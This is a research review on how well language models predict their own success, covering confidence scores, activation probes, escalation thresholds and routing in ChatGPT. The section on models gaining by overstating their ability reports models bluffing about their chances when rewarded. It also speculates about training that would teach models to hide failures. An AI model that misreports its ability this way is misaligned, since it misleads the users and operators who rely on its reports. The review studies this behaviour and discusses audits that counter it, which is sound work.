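In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic distinguished P(True), the probability that a written answer is correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model can answer a question. They found that models could give fairly well-calibrated estimates when suitably prompted. They also trained a predictor of P(IK) and tested it on other kinds of task.

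Later results were less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, and found that they could recognise the limits of their knowledge to some extent, but much less well than people can. Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence in words or numbers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues found the stated confidence was often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

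### Predictions before and during coding work

In most of this early work, researchers asked models to state their confidence after answering. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked for it beforehand in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, and then studied how the models used it.

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They told each model not to solve the problem, warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model then attempted the problem in a separate conversation. They switched off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

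Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models overestimated theirs less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models could tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones better than chance. Most of the Claude models had a lower AUC on this task than several of the Llama and GPT models, but only the Claude models improved with capability.

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in a row, each for one Python problem. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. It could see earlier offers and their outcomes, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Half of the problems were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that accepted only the solvable ones would make an average of 50 cents per offer. Each model went through 512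 such sequences.

Experience helped some models but not others. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning roughly zero profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after seeing that they had failed about half of the problems they attempted.

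The models that earned more did so mostly by accepting fewer offers. Their AUC rose only slightly. This makes sense if a model already has some skill at ranking problems by how likely it is to get them right, but accepts too many offers to benefit from it. With the same bell curves as before, a model with an AUC of 0.7 that accepts 100 offers breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, it gets about 32 right and 18 wrong, for a profit of $14.

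Barkan and colleagues also found that, with few exceptions, a model accepted an offer when its stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined when it was below. The threshold was generally cautious, so the poor decisions came from inflated estimates rather than risk-seeking. This pattern is weaker evidence about the models' actual confidence, because each model had to write its percentage immediately before its decision and may simply have kept the two consistent.

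The problems in this experiment were also easier to sort than ordinary requests. Barkan and colleagues used 271 problems that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising what is hard for language models in general. The experiment left out problems that only some of the original models had solved, where routing can help most.

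The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task with up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a piece of code. Each model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and again after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, though Barkan and colleagues had expected models' estimates to improve as they got to know the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting than after their first step.

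The Sonnet models' AUC rose early in the work and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which distinguished those tasks from the rest, but then it slowly rose on the failing tasks too. For several of these models, AUC recovered at the final prompt, which was about the submitted work, so a separate check at the end may be more useful than a running estimate. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without it, and sometimes worse.

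### Results from 2026

The newest models in those experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results for later ones vary a great deal from model to model.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer together with a probability. The questions covered calculations, spatial puzzles, exact words from famous books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the models with the Brier score, which is the average of

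(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 despite being among the newest. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-5, which scored 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting.

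A model can get a low Brier score partly by answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was better, so its confidence was generally higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Some of that gap may only reflect differences between types of question, such as a calculation and a question about a kiosk, which a table of task types could capture just as well.

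GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer questions from evidence. It stated at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. The result was almost the same when the evidence was buried. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one. Its stated confidence also covered a wider range, which leaves more room to set a threshold.

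In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict its success on much harder problems. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave each a probability, then worked on them for about three weeks, with several copies researching and reviewing in parallel. Khaitan and colleagues removed eight conjectures that had already been settled and five with faulty statements.

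On the remaining 87, the stated chances averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are useless as probabilities, since a flat 50% for every conjecture would have earned a better Brier score. But they ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714. The 17 conjectures with a stated chance of 75% or more were over three times as likely to be resolved as the others (23.5% against 7.1%), so a mathematician with time for only a few would have done well to start with those given the highest chances.

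Even that finding is uncertain, because it rests on nine successes. A standard approximation gives an AUC from about 0.5 to 0.9, and some of the solved conjectures were closely related. The design also makes the overconfidence look worse than it might be on ordinary requests, because a model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick the ones it has overrated.

Changing how a model expresses confidence may not remove the problem either. In a game described in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models tended to behave overconfidently on reasoning questions, especially when they had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list.

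### Signals inside the model

Besides asking for a percentage, researchers can test what an open model can predict about itself by reading its activations before it writes anything. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results to produce a score.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one with almost no machinery. They ran six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia questions and recorded the activations at the last word of each question. They averaged the activations for questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other:

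w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The result is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. As few as 160 questions were enough to train a reasonably good probe.

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only an embedding of the question. On more trivia questions, the embedding classifier did slightly better. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the probe did clearly better. Its AUC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than the best alternative's for the birth years of notable people, and 0.05 to 0.18 higher for the countries of cities. The models that sometimes answered "I don't know" unprompted tended to do so on questions with low probe scores.

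None of the methods worked on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. But activations can hold information about success in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained their probes on mathematics problems and reached an AUC of about 0.8 with two Qwen models specialised in the subject. Probes apparently have to be trained on mathematics problems to predict success on them.

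The signal gets weaker when a model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B at three levels of reasoning effort, taking its most common answer from five attempts. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the words in each problem.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, small neural network | AUC, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
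| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe may predict less well at higher reasoning effort because success depends more on steps the model hasn't taken yet. But the neural network recovered much of the signal at high effort, so some of it may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read. When Lugoloobi and colleagues instead predicted the share of attempts that would succeed, on a different set of problems, the neural network did far worse than the linear probe at high effort, so it's unclear whether the signal is lost or only harder to read.

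The same activations predicted how hard people find a problem much better than they predicted the model's own success. On problems from an American school competition, the rank correlation between the probe's estimate and human difficulty was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Part of that difference may be noise, since the success rate for GPT-OSS came from only five attempts per problem. Even so, an operator who uses a model's activations to estimate difficulty could easily end up measuring difficulty for people rather than for the model. GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that people find hard, including many that it solved reliably, so the length of its reasoning is a poor sign that it will fail.

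A router built on these probes reached 92% accuracy on the MATH benchmark, matching GPT-OSS at high effort at 70% lower cost. It chose among five options, three of which were the same model at different effort levels. On GSM8K, a single small model was as accurate as GPT-OSS at high effort for about a seventh of the cost, so always using that model would have been enough.

Some other methods need no labelled examples, and others wait until the model has started writing. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Internal Confidence, a score that requires no training and can be computed before the model starts its answer. On three datasets of facts and mathematics, it was better than a range of alternatives at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and it was much faster than methods that need the model to answer first. Yang and colleagues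 got poor results from untrained methods that use only the question. On mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter model, none scored above 0.57 on their measure of good decisions, compared with 0.80 after training.

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) introduces Gnosis, a small add-on that reads a model's internal signals as it generates an answer, without changing the model. Gnosis can predict failure from a partial answer, so a system could stop early and escalate the request. This makes it useful for cascades, but because it evaluates an attempt in progress, it provides little evidence about whether a model could have predicted failure from the question alone.

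### Present but unreported?

Since probes can beat stated confidence, models may have accurate information about their own limits that they fail to report. There is some direct support for this. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct option in a model's activations and another to find the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model's own answers, and the second was often over 90% accurate, so the activations contained information about both the right answer and the model's wrong choice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on true and false statements, where probes could separate the two in the early to middle stages of processing but not always later.

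That conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of graded examples, while the model that states a percentage has usually had no such training. The probe may be picking up facts about the question from the activations, such as how obscure a town is, and learning from the grades that this model does badly on obscure towns. In Ashuach and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, a model's own activations had only a small advantage over other models' activations, and only on facts, which fits this explanation.

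A fairer test gives the model's own report the same training as the probe, and when Yang and colleagues did this, the trained report did better. So the untrained report leaves out information that the model can learn to use. Nobody has shown how much of that information the model had already organised into anything like a judgement of itself before the training.

### Training for calibrated confidence

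Ordinary training may be part of the cause. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this kind of training made calibration worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a related finding from the AbstentionBench benchmark that fine-tuning for reasoning could make models worse at declining questions that have no answer.

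Damani and colleagues' alternative has the model reason, answer and then state a number for its confidence, with a reward that also depends on calibration. The Brier score shows how a reward can make honesty pay. If a model's real chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the stated confidence q, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if its stated confidence is 70%, and 0.29 if it is 99%.

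They report that the method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, both on the kinds of task used in training and on unfamiliar ones. It also did better than separate classifiers trained to score finished answers. This is the most encouraging evidence that calibrated confidence can carry over to new kinds of task, but the model states its confidence only after reasoning, when the operator has already paid for most of the attempt.

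The evidence is mixed on how well success on unfamiliar tasks can be predicted before the attempt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, trained on trivia, also worked on other factual questions but failed on the math problems in GSM8K. Yang and colleagues' self-triage training carried over from mathematics to programming much better than to science. When the subject changes, predictions can also stay well calibrated on average but no longer rank requests reliably, or the reverse, so an operator moving to a new kind of work has to check both on a sample of graded requests.

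## Whether models hand over the right requests

A model can estimate its chance of success accurately and still hand over the wrong requests, because it also has to decide how low an estimate should be before it hands a request over. Suppose a model accurately estimates that it has a 70% chance of success on a request. With the earlier costs of $4 for an error and $1 for handing over, and a person who is always right, the model should hand over any request below 75%. If it only hands over requests below 55%, it will keep this one when it shouldn't.

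### Eight models with different thresholds

In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju measured where models set this threshold. They had eight models predict real human decisions: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

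To separate each model's threshold for escalating from its estimate of its own accuracy, the study added hints about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The study then fitted a line to each model's choices to find the accuracy at which that model escalated half the time.

| Family | Accuracy at which the model escalates half the time | |
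|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Mistral Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but in the GPT-5 family the reverse is true.

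Nobody had told the models what errors or escalations cost, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator with the costs above would lose money with either GPT-5 model. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a prediction with a 60% chance of being right, risking an expected $1.60 to save $1. GPT-5-nano would usually escalate a prediction with an 85% chance of being right, paying $1 to avoid an expected loss of 60 cents.

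DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of loan decisions without a hint and the same share with a hint that accuracy was 90%, they took 90% as its self-estimate. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect because it assumes that a model's self-estimate affects its decisions the same way a hint does.

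Overconfident models weren't always reckless. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate, 97%, but also one of the highest thresholds. An operator therefore has to measure both the self-estimate and the threshold.

### Teaching a model the rule

The simplest way to correct a model's escalation threshold is to tell it the costs. DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation, and tested them with and without extra reasoning. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost, given the accuracy stated in the hint.

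| Choices that minimised expected cost | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs was enough to help GPT-5-mini, but Qwen also needed extra reasoning to benefit. Without the stated costs, extra reasoning improved Qwen's predictions but also made it escalate less, so its choices didn't improve. The results with extra reasoning are less certain because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

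Fine-tuning worked far better. The training examples showed Qwen how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Afterwards, Qwen made the right choice almost every time, including on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

Without the hint, this near-perfect score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it invented the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

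Even 84% overstates the model's skill, because a made-up estimate of its chance of being right is often good enough. If an error is 50 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold for acting is 98%, and any estimate between 75% and 85% leads the model to escalate. If an error is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and any estimate in that range leads it to act. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it the rule but not how to estimate its own chances.

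An operator can do the same arithmetic with a line of ordinary software that applies the threshold to the model's stated probability. The model then only has to supply the estimate.

### One sentence of doubt

Models that reason in writing before answering can include remarks about their own confidence. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested whether such remarks affect what a model does next. The researchers let a model reason about a problem, stopped it just before the end, and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called a tool for help.

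One question was whether Gandhi had watched the television show *Bonanza*. A Qwen3 model had already worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and the show began in 1959, but it still searched the web for both dates after a sentence expressing doubt.

The main experiment tested nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families on two sets of multi-step questions. Saxena and Upadhyay's first measure, sensitivity, is the share of problems on which a model called the tool after the sentence expressing doubt, minus the share after the sentence expressing confidence. The median sensitivity was 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, had sensitivities between 53 and 70 points.

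The other measure, targeting, applies to the decisions that the sentence changed. A change counts as right if the model switched to using the tool on a problem it had failed without help, or to answering on its own on a problem it had solved that way. A median of 42% of the changes were right.

The chance level for this measure depends on how often the model would fail, so it isn't fixed at 50%. Suppose a model can solve 75 of 100 problems and tries to answer them all, until a sentence of doubt makes it call the tool on 20. If those 20 are random, on average 5 are problems it would have failed, so 25% of the changes are right. Saxena and Upadhyay calculated a chance level for each model and task by picking the same number of changes at random. The models beat chance by a median of 2 points.

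Results varied a lot around that median. The smallest Qwen3 model beat chance by 18.8 points on one set of questions, while a small Gemma model did 7.9 points worse than chance. A low score doesn't always show that a model selects the wrong decisions to change. A model that always follows the sentence changes every decision it can, so it makes no selection and can't beat chance.

The researchers wrote the two inserted sentences and added them to every problem, whether or not the model was about to be right, so they aren't real self-reports. A model's own doubts might appear more often on problems it would fail, in which case a model that always followed them would delegate well. The experiment shows that words about confidence can control the decision, but not that a model's own doubts are useless. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task, models with no inserted sentence called the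 tool more often on problems they had failed alone. The median difference was 5.6 points.

In a further test, Saxena and Upadhyay replaced the tool with a free expert and told the models in the prompt that it would return a correct answer. The open models still answered 19% to 96% of the problems themselves. They had failed 11% to 45% of those same problems when working without a tool. Saxena and Upadhyay conclude that a model with this habit "should not be the sole gatekeeper" of its access to stronger tools.

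### What makes self-report fragile

In self-triage, the same model gives the answer and judges it, so a single gap in knowledge can cause both a wrong answer and misplaced confidence in it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models from four families stated higher confidence in invented facts than in correct answers, with an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A router that relied on those reports would keep the invented facts and escalate many of the correct answers. By contrast, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of models that mark students' answers, found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities or agreement among samples.

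Wording can also change the decision without changing the model's ability. Saxena and Upadhyay found that a neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", usually made little difference, but on one set of questions it cut the largest Qwen3 model's use of the tool by 31.4 points, more than the sentence of confidence did. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) similarly reports that, on equally hard tasks, instructions that praise caution produce a different mix of hedged answers and confident errors than instructions that praise confident brevity. An operator who edits a prompt to get shorter answers could therefore change how many requests the model escalates.

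A new model version can have the same effect. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini have thresholds 38 points apart, which suggests how far escalation could shift when an operator replaces one model with a closely related one and changes nothing else.

### When a model gains by overstating its ability

A model may also misstate its ability because it gains from doing so. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the game, a user decides whether to do a task herself or delegate it to the model. The model earns 0.10 whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. She gains 1.00 from a finished task but loses 0.50 in effort if she does it herself, so delegating is worthwhile only if the model's chance of success is above 60%.

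Arghal and colleagues told the model its true chance of success, which was 85% on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones, so a false report could not be a mistake about its own ability. The model reported the high chance on 56% of the hard tasks. It almost never understated its ability, reporting the high chance on 98.3% of the easy tasks.

They also proved that honest reporting is not a stable outcome in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The model could then bluff without damaging its reputation, so it would have an incentive to do so.

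In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Arghal and colleagues compared its reports in the game with those it gave when asked directly.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
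| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game made the model more overconfident, and its reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when models competed. Six models each offered a search result and a confidence score, and the system used the two results with the highest scores. When the instructions rewarded a model for being selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score, which on its own makes honest confidence scores the best strategy, reduced the rise to 0.070.

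The penalty didn't remove the exaggeration because it barely increases when a model overstates its chance of success slightly. Overstating by d raises the expected penalty by d² times the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1, overstating by 0.05 adds 0.0025. If that is enough to get the model selected, and selection is worth 0.01, the model gains a net 0.0075 by exaggerating.

Both studies show that models exaggerate when the prompt describes a reward for it. Arghal and colleagues also told their model that it was "strategic", meaning that its reports need not be true. Neither study shows that a deployed model exaggerates when nobody has mentioned a reward.

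Training could create the same incentive without anyone intending it. A small model rewarded for keeping costs down might learn to keep requests it can't handle. A model judged only on the requests it keeps might learn to pass on anything risky. For example, a small model that can correctly answer 80 of 100 requests could raise its success rate from 80% to 96% by keeping only the 50 easiest and getting 48 right. The operator would then pay to use a stronger model for 32 requests that the small one could have answered.

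There is little direct evidence of this in routing. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, a small model stopped delegating when training penalized delegation too heavily, but the reward favored this behavior, and the model made no false claim about its ability. Reinforcement learning can damage calibration even without rewarding exaggeration, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) cites a finding that later supervised training repaired this damage.

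### Calibrating on logged outcomes

An operator doesn't have to take a stated probability at face value. If the model has attempted a sample of real requests, and people or software have graded the answers, the operator can look up how often each level of stated confidence turned out to be right. This invented example uses 500 graded requests:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
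| 95% or more | 300 | 84% |
| 80–94% | 120 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 80 | 45% |

If the threshold is 75% accuracy, the operator should escalate every request for which the model states less than 95% confidence. A router that took the stated numbers literally would also keep the middle group, where 30% of the answers would be wrong. As with confidence tokens, the confidence reports only have to rank requests by risk. *READY or Not* (2026) makes the same point.

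Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale, so a threshold such as 50% may flag almost nothing. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* therefore recommends setting the threshold from the scores a model actually gives. A strict standard may also leave little to automate. Even in the paper's best runs, only about 11% to 20% of the marks qualified under a 5% limit on errors.

One table may not fit all requests. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that self-reports predicted success better on factual questions than on questions that required a lot of reasoning. A medical model's confidence about a drug dose may therefore be more reliable than its confidence about treating a patient with several illnesses. Models are also less well calibrated in languages with little training data, according to evidence cited in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026). A separate table for each group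 of requests solves this, but it requires more graded answers, and the operator has to rebuild the tables for every new model version.

Calibration can't restore information that the reports no longer contain. Arghal and colleagues calculated that their model's bluffing removed 68% of the benefit a trusting user would have got from an honest model. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the model bluffed, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were bluffs.

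### Checks from outside

A second model can estimate the first one's chances of success, so that the first doesn't have to judge itself, but the second may have less information to go on. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) found that other capable models' estimates of gpt-oss's success were weaker and less well calibrated than gpt-oss's own.

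Those outsiders were guessing about a model whose record they hadn't studied. Xiao and colleagues found that an outsider trained on that record can do about as well as the model itself. An outside judge therefore needs the same graded outcomes that a calibration table does. Checking the finished answer doesn't require those outcomes if software can test the work, but the operator has to pay for the attempt.

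### Random audits of kept requests

When a small model keeps a request, ordinary logs don't show what the stronger model would have answered, and the user may not notice a mistake. An operator can find these mistakes by grading a random sample of the small model's answers.

Suppose the small model keeps 10,000 requests a day and gets 8% of them wrong. An audit of 2% covers 200 requests and finds about 16 errors, which gives an estimated error rate of 8%, plus or minus about 3.8 points. Auditing 1,000 requests reduces the margin to 1.7 points. The sample has to be random, because an audit of only the low-confidence answers would miss the confident mistakes that self-triage lets through. The operator can also have the small model attempt some of the requests it passed on, to find out how many it could have answered.

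In the running example, getting the strong model's answers to 200 requests costs $2, but the strong model is wrong on 10% of requests. A disagreement between the two models therefore doesn't prove that the small one made the error, and someone still has to settle those cases.

Audits can also change what a model gains by exaggerating its confidence. Zhou and colleagues combined them with compensation, which deducts whatever a model gains from being selected. When the system audits a result, it uses a Brier penalty to score the model's stated confidence against the real outcome. With the penalty alone, the models' reports differed from their original confidence by 0.325 on average. Adding compensation reduced this to 0.007. But in this test a tool showed the models the expected payoff of every possible report, so the result is little evidence of how honestly they would report without it.

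Rare audits also make the payoffs erratic. If the system audits a tenth of the results, each audited score has to count ten times as much to keep the average the same. In Zhou and colleagues' two tests, this made the variance of the payments 15 and 30 times as high as with full auditing, and in more than half of the rounds the system audited nothing. The method also requires the operator to know what selection is worth to the model. When that value was off by 5%, compensation chose the intended pair of results only about 15% of the time. A version that also charges each model for displacing others did so 46.5% of the time.

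*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies the same problem mathematically, for an examiner who can check only some of the candidates. It also requires that an honest candidate never be graded below its real ability, whatever the others report.

Such proofs assume that participants act in their own interest, which language models may not do. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two Llama models took part in an auction where the best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to the bidder. The winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B.

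## What went wrong in services that route their users

Benchmarks test a router on requests with known answers. In a public service, the router can also break down, the company can change the routing rules overnight, and users may object to a correct answer in an unfamiliar tone. Companies publish very little about where their routers send requests, so the evidence comes mostly from help pages, executives' posts and users' complaints. These sources can show that a failure happened and what the company told its users, but they rarely show how common the failure was or whether users would have been better off without a router.

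### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as several models behind one name. In the technical document published with the release, called a system card, OpenAI lists a fast model for most questions, gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model for harder ones, gpt-5-thinking. A router chose between them for each request based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got mini versions of the two models instead.

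OpenAI kept training the router on three live signals: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two record users' preferences, which can favor wrong answers. Someone who can't spot an error in a tax calculation may prefer the quicker reply, and a router trained on that preference would send fewer tax questions to the reasoning model. The system card doesn't give the weight of each signal.

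GPT-5's router broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X the next day that the outage had lasted for part of the day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to adjust when the router chose the reasoning model and to make it clearer which model was answering.

Every request passes through the router, so one fault can lower the quality of the whole service even while all the models work normally. In the running example, suppose a router as good as the oracle breaks and sends every request to the cheap model. Accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, but the cost also falls, from $2.35 to $1 per 1,000 requests. An operator who watches only for error messages and rising bills would not notice the fault. Sending everything to the strong model during a fault would limit the loss of accuracy to 5 percentage points, but it would cost $10 per 1,000 requests and might need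 more computing capacity than the operator has. NVIDIA's escalation router, described earlier, is designed to stay with the cheap model when its judge fails.

The complaints about GPT-5 that week don't measure the effect of the outage alone, because OpenAI removed older models from consumer accounts at the same time. The blogger Willison (2025) recorded that each account lost them as soon as it received GPT-5, and that existing conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Some users wanted GPT-4o back for its own sake. Altman agreed on 8 August to restore it for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users.

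OpenAI also brought back manual choice for GPT-5. It had hoped the router would make the model menu unnecessary, but on 12 August Altman announced three settings (Zeff, 2025, *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated*). Auto kept the router, while Fast and Thinking let users bypass it.

### The end of most automatic switching

In November 2025, GPT-5.1 added a form of self-triage after the outside router. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the Auto setting would continue to route each request, while GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model, could decide for itself when to think before responding.

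On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximise choice", according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*.

Press reports gave other reasons for the withdrawal. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but reduced the number of daily users, because people preferred fast answers to better ones. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. OpenAI's announcement confirms the withdrawal, but the explanation about daily users is less certain because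 the summary is second-hand and doesn't give the size of the drop.

The cost explanation is plausible even for a rise to only 7%. Suppose the figures are shares of requests and a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one. Raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% would then increase the average cost per request by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times the cost of a fast answer. A company could want both lower costs and more daily users, so the reported reasons are compatible, and an outsider can't tell which mattered most.

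The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught its users that slower answers can be better. The figures give this view some support. If reasoning use among free users was under 1% when they had to ask for it, leaving the choice to them gives nearly all of them the fast model, including those with hard questions.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI moved it into a menu called Configure in a 2026 redesign. In June, OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described Instant as able to pass complex requests to Thinking. In August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the amount of thinking and announced a "Think" button for free users, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

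On 14 September 2026, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users too. Its *ChatGPT release notes* give no reason. By October, even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changed the thinking level for these users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* give the rules for organisations as of late November.

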